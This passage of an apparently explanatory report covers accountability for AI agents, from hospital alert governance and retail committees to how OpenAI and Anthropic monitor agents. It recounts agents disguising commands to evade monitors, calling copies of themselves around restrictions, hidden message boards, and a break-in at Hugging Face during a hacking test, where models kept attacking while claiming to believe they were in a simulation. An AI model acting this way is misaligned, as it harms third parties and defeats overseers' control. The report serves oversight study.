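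A second group interviewed people who worked with the alert and found the explanation. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions patients needed. The alert was originally for infection control administrators, but somebody had later extended it to bedside nurses. Nurses at the affected site, many of them new, didn't think handling it was their job. Their patients also had more complicated infections than those elsewhere. The team recommended showing the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

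The override data showed where to look, but talking to nurses revealed the cause. Mayo's executives had dashboards that showed the same trends but not the reasons for them. This suggests that a committee that sees a rising override rate should send someone to ask the staff about it before ordering a technical fix. The refund agent's controllers may likewise be overriding it because the returns policy has changed, even though the software hasn't.

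Mayo also found that alerts had no clear owner once they were in use. The people who requested an alert reported on its value after launch, but it was unclear who had clinical responsibility for it after that. The study recommends a continuing owner for each alert, a measure similar to the register entry suggested for each AI agent.

#### Reading the angry comments

Partners HealthCare discovered five alert malfunctions by accident, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. A student researcher reviewing overrides noticed something odd in the comments. Doctors had reported the faults in the only box on the screen, and the hospital hadn't been reading what they wrote there.

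Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then reviewed the comments on every rule that had at least ten. They found malfunctions in 26% of all active rules in the system. *Cranky comments* calls this a lower bound and recommends that hospitals regularly monitor all comments or, if they lack the staff, search them for a list of irritable words. The retailer could do the same search in an afternoon.

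Overrides can't reveal that an alert has stopped appearing, because nobody can override a warning they never see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that this kind of failure is especially hard to detect and that malfunctions often go on for a long time. Common causes included software upgrades, changed codes and accidental edits. If a refund agent stopped sending large claims to controllers, its override rate would still look good. The committee's thresholds should therefore include minimums, so that a line that usually sends controllers 200 cases a week triggers an alert when it sends none.

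#### What happened when hospitals removed alerts?

VUMC recruited clinicians to review its alerts in a programme called Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, say it aimed to improve safety and quality and reduce burnout. The hospital made it a game in which volunteers earned scores and prizes for their effect on the system. It removed some alerts, changed when others appeared or who saw them, and left some unchanged because they already worked well (VUMC, 2022).

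Giving prizes for impact could encourage volunteers to remove useful alerts. VUMC reduced this risk by letting volunteers only recommend changes, which the programme's sponsors decided on themselves or sent to the relevant clinical governance committee. A retailer could similarly reward controllers for suggesting improvements to an agent, as long as someone who couldn't win a prize approved the changes.

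Hospitals can quickly reduce the number of alerts that interrupt staff. Chaparro and Hussain told a conference that their project cut these alerts by 35% across the hospital within three months. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* projected that turning off four alerts and refining others would remove 32% of irrelevant alerts.

It is much harder to show that patients are as safe after a committee removes alerts, because the committee can count the alerts but not the doctors who would have noticed one of them. Al Wahsh and colleagues say the long-term effects of their method on patients and alert fatigue still need study. So when the retailer's committee removes a check on its agent, it should keep sampling the cases that the check used to catch.

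### How committees fail

Late reports are the simplest failure. In April, a committee can carefully discuss February's figures when the agent has been running on a new model since March. Warnings can also reach the right people before anyone grasps their importance. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised communication between AI agents in May 2026, but its wider significance became clear only in a July audit. They argue that an organisation should record the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it. For the furniture refunds, this interval would be one day with the weekly trigger and about six weeks without it.

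Committees can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. The lawyer may assume that the engineer tested the agent, while the engineer assumes that the lawyer would have objected to anything dangerous, and the minutes attribute the approval to the whole committee. People outside the committee also try to pass on responsibility. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Akira Bell, chief information officer at the research company Mathematica, says that colleagues sometimes want her to make a project easy for them and own its risk, which she considers incompatible.

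Participants at a New York roundtable in June 2026 argued that a single owner for everything an agent does is often among those least able to control the outcome, because the agent's work may cross several departments. Risk.net published their views in *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, an article paid for by a third party and based on an event held with Cisco, a technology company that sells products to companies with this concern. The objection is fair, but it applies more to an agent's whole performance than to a committee's decision. The minutes of the meeting that approved the refund agent can name the person who proposed approval, the chair, the person who made the decision, the people who supplied the evidence and any member who objected.

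A committee may also be able to approve agents but not stop them. The *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* roundtable observed that committee reviews don't control an agent at the moment it retrieves data or uses a tool. If the committee votes to suspend the refund agent, someone still has to revoke its access to the payment system. If that person reports to the agent's owner, and the owner disagrees with the vote, the agent may still be paying refunds days later. The committee should be able to instruct the security team directly, which should then report the time of the agent's last payment.

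Even a committee with real power may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest. They observe that a warning has little force if recipients know an order will never follow. A retail committee that has issued four final warnings to the same owner is in a similar position.

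Advisory committees can be useful. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet examines proposed laws before parliament votes. It can't block a law, but its opinion appears alongside the bill, so the public can see when the government ignores it. An AI committee without stop authority could similarly have some influence if the board received its objections unedited.

Strict committees can also fail, because people avoid them. Bell told the same panel that the ways staff worked around governance kept her up at night. Mathematica stopped using the word "governance" internally and presented the process as help with building things. The speed of the process probably matters more than its name. An employee who waits six weeks for permission to use an agent that summarises meetings may well use one without permission, and that agent won't appear in any report.

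### Would publishing the decisions help?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to publish who decided, and whether anyone has tested the power to stop. They address AI laboratories first, but would ask the same questions of hospitals, banks and any other company that uses AI in its decisions. An acceptable answer has four parts: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that there isn't one.

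A published entry for the refund agent might name the head of customer operations and record that on 3 February he approved refunds of up to £50. It might add that committee members challenged four decisions about the agent this year and changed two, and that an auditor watched a controller stop the agent's payments on 12 May. If nobody has run that test, the last line would read "we have not yet tested a stop", which is partly meant to be embarrassing to publish.

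The public would see only a summary, and the evidence would stay with an independent overseer with the power to halt certain actions. The record would name any decision-maker who overrode a warning.

Publication would deal with some of the failures above. Responsibility is harder to evade when an approval has one person's name on it, and a stop that an outsider has watched is known to work in practice. Publication wouldn't make reports arrive sooner, help a committee understand them, or ensure that the named person faces consequences. The paper itself warns that a name is "decoration" if the record can't change anything.

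Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication costs money but don't estimate how much. As a rough estimate, a retailer with 40 agents would need 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one employee's working year, if each entry takes four hours a year to write and check and each agent's yearly stop test occupies three people for two hours. Tests also interrupt service. The cost per agent would be much higher for a system that is difficult to stop safely, and the fixed costs would be a greater burden on a small company than on a large one.

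The harm to people is harder to estimate. Someone whose name is public may avoid hard cases, as a controller who fears blame might. A list of decision-makers also shows outsiders whom to put pressure on. Angry customers might turn up at the home of the head of customer operations, and a fraudster could take advantage of knowing that stopping payments takes 40 minutes on a Sunday. The retailer could publish the date and result of each test and keep the timings private.

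Someone also has to check the answers, or companies will publish vague ones. Under the proposal, an independent body of five to seven members, which doesn't exist yet, would judge each answer and publish its reasons. Laboratories and investors would pay for it through a levy, with no contributor giving more than 20%, and it would close after two years if none of them took part. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in organisations keeping records of their decisions. The paper's fifty historical examples, from juries to circuit breakers, show that people have often wanted someone able to say no. The authors describe them as illustrations and don't claim they prove the scheme would work for AI.

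A retailer could try most of this internally by posting the entries where its staff can read them. The controllers would know whether the test on 12 May happened.

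## How do AI laboratories oversee the agents they run themselves?

AI laboratories also deploy agents themselves. Their engineers use them to write code, and the companies run many more in training and tests, sometimes on models that customers can't yet buy and with the usual safeguards switched off. Like the retailer's committee, a laboratory has to make sure a warning gets from the person who first sees it to someone who can act on it.

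### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. After a session ends, an AI model reads everything the agent saw and did, along with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). This monitor grades the severity of any misbehaviour, and the more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. At the time the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the remaining traffic came from unusual or local set-ups.

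The monitor caught agents disguising commands to avoid other monitors, calling copies of themselves to get around a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought these agents were too eager to finish the user's task. It had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer.

People still have to decide what the monitor's findings mean. In one session, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, until the agent began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to extreme confusion. Some outsiders thought the agent was seriously trying to make the questions stop, which would be a more worrying explanation.

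OpenAI compared the monitor with reports from employees and found that it had flagged everything they reported and other cases too. One critic objected that this is a low bar, and the objection is a good one, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions and staff notice the ten most obvious. A monitor that flags those ten and 20 others has caught everything staff noticed but missed 70 sessions. OpenAI could learn more by planting misbehaviour designed to escape the monitor, as the retailer's supervisor did with invented refunds. A researcher on the project said such testing was a high priority.

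Critics also asked why a model should be trusted to report on one like itself. The same researcher agreed this was a concern and said OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

A review after the session can't prevent anything, though a programmer can usually undo a bad change to code. OpenAI also monitored many of its training runs this way. It did not monitor the tests in which its agents broke into another company's systems that July.

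### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in?

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for answers to a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards its customers get, to measure everything the models could do. It intended to keep the agents off the internet.

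People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The significance didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
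| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents, which were using an internal software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the same service | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
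| 7 July | Leaders still didn't understand the agents' communication | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

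The staff on call on 27 June had the best early chance to stop the agents. Two weeks before the break-in, they had a current alert and had traced it to the right test. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack may have looked like evidence that the test was working. OpenAI describes the staff's input as advice and doesn't identify who would have decided whether to stop the agents.

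Different people handled the outage eight days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or of why the agents' communication mattered. But the team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the board. OpenAI hasn't explained why the information wasn't passed on, and says it is still reviewing the process. Trading firms have suffered similar damage because warnings went unheeded, but at OpenAI some of the staff had read the warning and understood part of it.

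The leaders treated the events of 5 July as a software security problem, and they handled that problem quite well. Their staff fixed the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's developer the next day. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which removed the most visible sign that something was wrong with the agents. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had started another board.

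After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating part of the same incident. They realised this on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders sent the credentials they had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Without the new alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have kept asking questions as a worried customer.

Stopping the agents took longer than discovering them. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI needed nine days to be sure it had stopped the models, so it did not have the kind of stop that the retailer's auditor tested on a Saturday.

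OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much the early signs mattered. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, also emphasises missed warnings and gaps in governance.

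### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when its more capable models use tools in tests or training. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule would have stopped the 27 June run unless somebody showed that it was safe. The run continued that day because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule is probably the most useful change OpenAI has made, but it will sometimes interrupt harmless work. If managers don't accept the delays, staff will learn to find reasons to call alerts false.

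These agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July they were sharing Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after its systems first disclosed confidential data, according to the timeline in the technical report. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond, and on a way to halt every test of a given type across the company. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

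OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but its researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying what happened. A page would also have helped only if staff acted on it. They let the run go on after an alert in June, so stopping the break-in would have depended on the new 30-minute rule as much as on the monitors.

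The company also plans to centralise its response to incidents. The difficulty in July was partly that the agents' behaviour didn't belong to one team. Security staff understood the break-in, while researchers who study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) were better able to see why cooperation between agents was a bad sign. OpenAI is adding rules to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan that will set out:

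- which behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents communicating across separate runs without permission
- which teams must take part in the response
- who can pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart

The last item would have helped most in June. In August it was still a promise, and OpenAI had not named the posts that would hold these powers.

### Anthropic lets software stop the agent first

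Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. A misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the following month the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, to detect agents that probe the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

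At Anthropic, a person learns of a stop after it happens, while at OpenAI a person usually has to order it. Anthropic's method suits tests well, because stopping one by mistake wastes some computing time and the test can be run again. But the method depends on the classifier detecting the behaviour, because any action the classifier misses goes ahead.

Anthropic used a similar classifier in its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. It had paused these environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed until people could review them. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of advanced agents, and started building controls to stop employees from accidentally running an agent with weaker protections.

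Its outside partners now have to follow similar practices if they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before each test, they should check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. They should also tell the monitor what the agent is allowed to do, because the monitor can't otherwise detect whether the agent has exceeded those limits.

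Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026, its automated checks were flagging training environments faster than people could review them. In April the company froze changes to those environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In some cases reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because tired staff can keep a run going by deciding too easily that an alert was false.

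Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored its coding agents more closely than its tests. It watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it says that outside tests were the biggest gap. Both companies had therefore put more of their monitoring on everyday coding than on the tests where they had deliberately removed the safeguards and a controller was most needed.

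### The search through old transcripts

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it reported in July. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August only because it was collecting files for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

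Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. Anthropic describes the search as deliberately broad, and it was, but a model did the final review, and nobody could check 9.2 million transcripts by hand. Having people read a random sample would help show how much Claude missed.

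The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Before Anthropic disclosed it, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest case then known took three months to find (Casar, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Unread logs can still be valuable after the fact, as Anthropic's were, but only if someone has a reason to check them.

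The search also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' statements. When researchers reran one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

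Those statements can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested its newer after-the-fact monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated. The live blocking system caught this behaviour reliably. This is good evidence for the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which hides the agent's own messages from the model that checks it. However, auto mode's classifiers would also have missed one of the three main incidents. Laboratories should keep reading the chain of thought, which has been very useful to OpenAI, but they also need at least one monitor that looks only at what the agent did.

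### Who has the formal authority to stop an agent?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different departments, assesses advanced models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees this work. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

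The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving important decisions about training and deployment. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils would review the company's plan when a model approached a dangerous level of capability.

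These arrangements deal mainly with whether to train or release a model, and they suit decisions that take weeks. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving needs to know right away whether she can stop it herself. The Safety Advisory Group can't help her much because it can only recommend a halt.

OpenAI has published the most useful answer to her question, because the responders it pages can end an experiment. It has said less about staff who notice something without being paged, like the team in May. At Anthropic the classifier stops the task, but the company's August account doesn't identify who receives the alert or who may restart the work. Casar had asked Anthropic when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He wrote in September that the company had not fully answered the first question and had not addressed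 the second.

Google's arrangements are harder to judge from outside. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how each company monitored them. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so it is hard to tell from the report how Google differs from the others.

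METR is unusually open about the limits of this exercise. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and companies could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its conclusions about risk may still be right, and by July the worry about agents acting without permission looked well founded.

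### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House accord on outside assessment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, makes the case for placing outside evaluators within AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release, which couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because it happened much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could also examine the company's monitors and how its staff respond to alerts. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hoped to do the work, but the dates support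 it, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the team will publish its risk assessments. A separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, covers the investigation of the four incidents and lets METR talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

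Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate or hold shares in it, and an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that they shouldn't have other significant business with it either. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run its partnership with Anthropic would hardly welcome a damning report. A bank would not let someone with a similar conflict of interest check a trader's positions.

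OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
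| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries NPR's report, adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships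 over time.

These restrictions matter because of what happened in May and June. Records of the test would have shown an outsider what the agents did. But to find out why the warning didn't reach the leaders, she would have had to talk to the people who saw it, and she wouldn't have known in advance whom to list.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right is an improvement on METR's pilot, in which a company could leave without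 anyone knowing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair given the published terms, though the programme is in its first phase and OpenAI may widen the access later.

Employees need permission to talk to evaluators, and they must also feel able to use it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to reproduce a CNBC report, says two of them blame their dismissal on how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who have heard the story may hesitate before telling an evaluator about a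 message board.

An evaluator's main power is to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. If METR found serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, someone at OpenAI would still have to decide whether to pause it. OpenAI could make the evaluation more useful by stating beforehand who will decide and how soon that person must respond.

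California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and accountability. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to explain under oath who decided on 27 June that the agents could keep running.

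## Can people answer for agents they cannot check action by action?

OpenAI and Anthropic use software to watch their agents because people can't read everything the agents do. A retailer with only a few dozen agents has the same problem. Someone can still answer for those agents, but mainly for the limits, tests and monitoring she chose, since she will never see most of their work.

### How much can one reviewer check?

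A person's span of control is the number of agents, or agent actions, that she oversees. If 40 agents each take 60 actions an hour, such as paying a refund or changing an order, together they take 2,400. A controller who needs two minutes per action can check 30 an hour, or 1.25% of them. Checking every action would require 80 controllers, two for each agent.

Suppose a fault affects one action in 1,000. The agents take 2.4 faulty actions an hour, but a random sample of 30 actions an hour will include one only about once every 33 hours. By then the agents will have taken about 80. There is more than a one-in-three chance that the controller's sample contains no faulty action in the first 33 hours, and a 5% chance that it contains none in the first 100.

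She may also look at a faulty action and approve it. Let *N* be the number of actions the agents take each hour, *n* the number she reviews, *p* the share that are faulty and *c* the share of faulty actions she recognises when she sees them. On average:

hours until she catches one = 1 / (*n* × *p* × *c*)

faulty actions by then = *N* / (*n* × *c*)

If she recognises 60% of the faulty actions she sees, she needs about 56 hours to catch one, and the agents take about 133 faulty actions in that time.

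The second formula doesn't include *p*. A rarer fault takes longer to find, but the agents make the same number of mistakes in the meantime. Even a controller who recognises every fault should expect about 80 bad actions before she catches one, whether the fault affects one action in 100 or one in 10,000.

She can find a fault much sooner by choosing what to review. Suppose all the faults are in refunds for part of a set, which make up 5% of the agents' actions. If she draws her 30 cases only from those refunds, one in 50 will be faulty. On average, she will see a faulty one in less than two hours, by which time the agents will have made about four bad refunds. But this only works if she guesses correctly where the faults are.

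### Do people notice when a machine is wrong?

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

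Attention also fades when little happens. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Rare errors are harder to spot even when a shift is short. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. The retailer's fault is ten times rarer than the tools were in that 1% condition.

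Experts working in their own field make mistakes similar to those of students and volunteers, who have little to lose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A retailer should therefore want experienced controllers but not expect them to catch every error.

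Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, which suggests that people who can override a system won't always do so when they should.

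The programmers who approved most of Anthropic's planted dangerous commands fit the same pattern.

### When does human review help?

People have caught a machine's errors in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Software gives each case a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

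The call workers had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit, even without understanding the fault, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A refund controller who opens the delivery record has a similar advantage. But the call workers considered each family's case individually, which no one could do at 2,400 decisions an hour.

Gaube and colleagues' framework includes three ways for oversight to work. A person can take over when the system reaches its limits, spot its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. The third is the most demanding and seems to be uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than both when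 people alone were better than the AI.

Companies are most likely to hand over a task when the agent is already better at it than their staff, but a human reviewer is likely to add least on those tasks. She may still help if she has evidence the agent lacks, such as something she learned by phoning the warehouse.

Software can also help people decide where to look. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system scored the scans of about half of nearly 106,000 women. One radiologist read most of those scans, and two read the riskiest. The other half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI-assisted screening detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. This shows that people can find more while checking less if something directs their attention well. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how often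 the radiologists corrected the software.

### Green's objection and Elish's crumple zone

Requiring people to check machines may do more harm than good if they are often poor at it. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on 41 policies. He finds that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then help to legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the official who reviews each output instead of defending the algorithm. If the system causes harm, the agency and the seller can blame that official.

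Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He then wants the public to have a say before the agency adopts it. A retailer's governance committee could require the same justification and evidence. When an owner asks it to approve an agent, the committee could consider whether it would still approve if the controllers caught no errors. If not, the owner should have to show how many errors the controllers do catch, for example by planting some.

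The Allegheny staff did perform some of the oversight expected of them, which partly answers Green's objection. But nobody could have known they had without studying their decisions. His objection is hardest to answer when an organisation assumes its reviewers are effective and never tests them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) focuses more on what happens to the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly the aircraft with confusing information from its instruments. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots'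 errors.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. An Uber test car was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

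Vasquez bore some blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert alone in a car that rarely required her to act, and Mackworth's volunteers had struggled with a similar task after half an hour. A fair investigation would examine what Vasquez did and what Uber had done to keep its drivers attentive.

Both objections apply to the retailer. If it makes one controller responsible for 2,400 actions an hour, the arrangement reassures the board, as Green predicts, and the controller is the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong.

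### Can someone answer for the whole process?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Risk.net, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also consider having a person check individual outputs of generative AI inadequate. The executives want financial firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they used AI.

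In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that the financial system may need more sophisticated ways to hold people accountable. At the Bank's roundtables with firms, several participants said their traditional ways of validating models would not be sustainable as agents spread (Bank of England, 2026).

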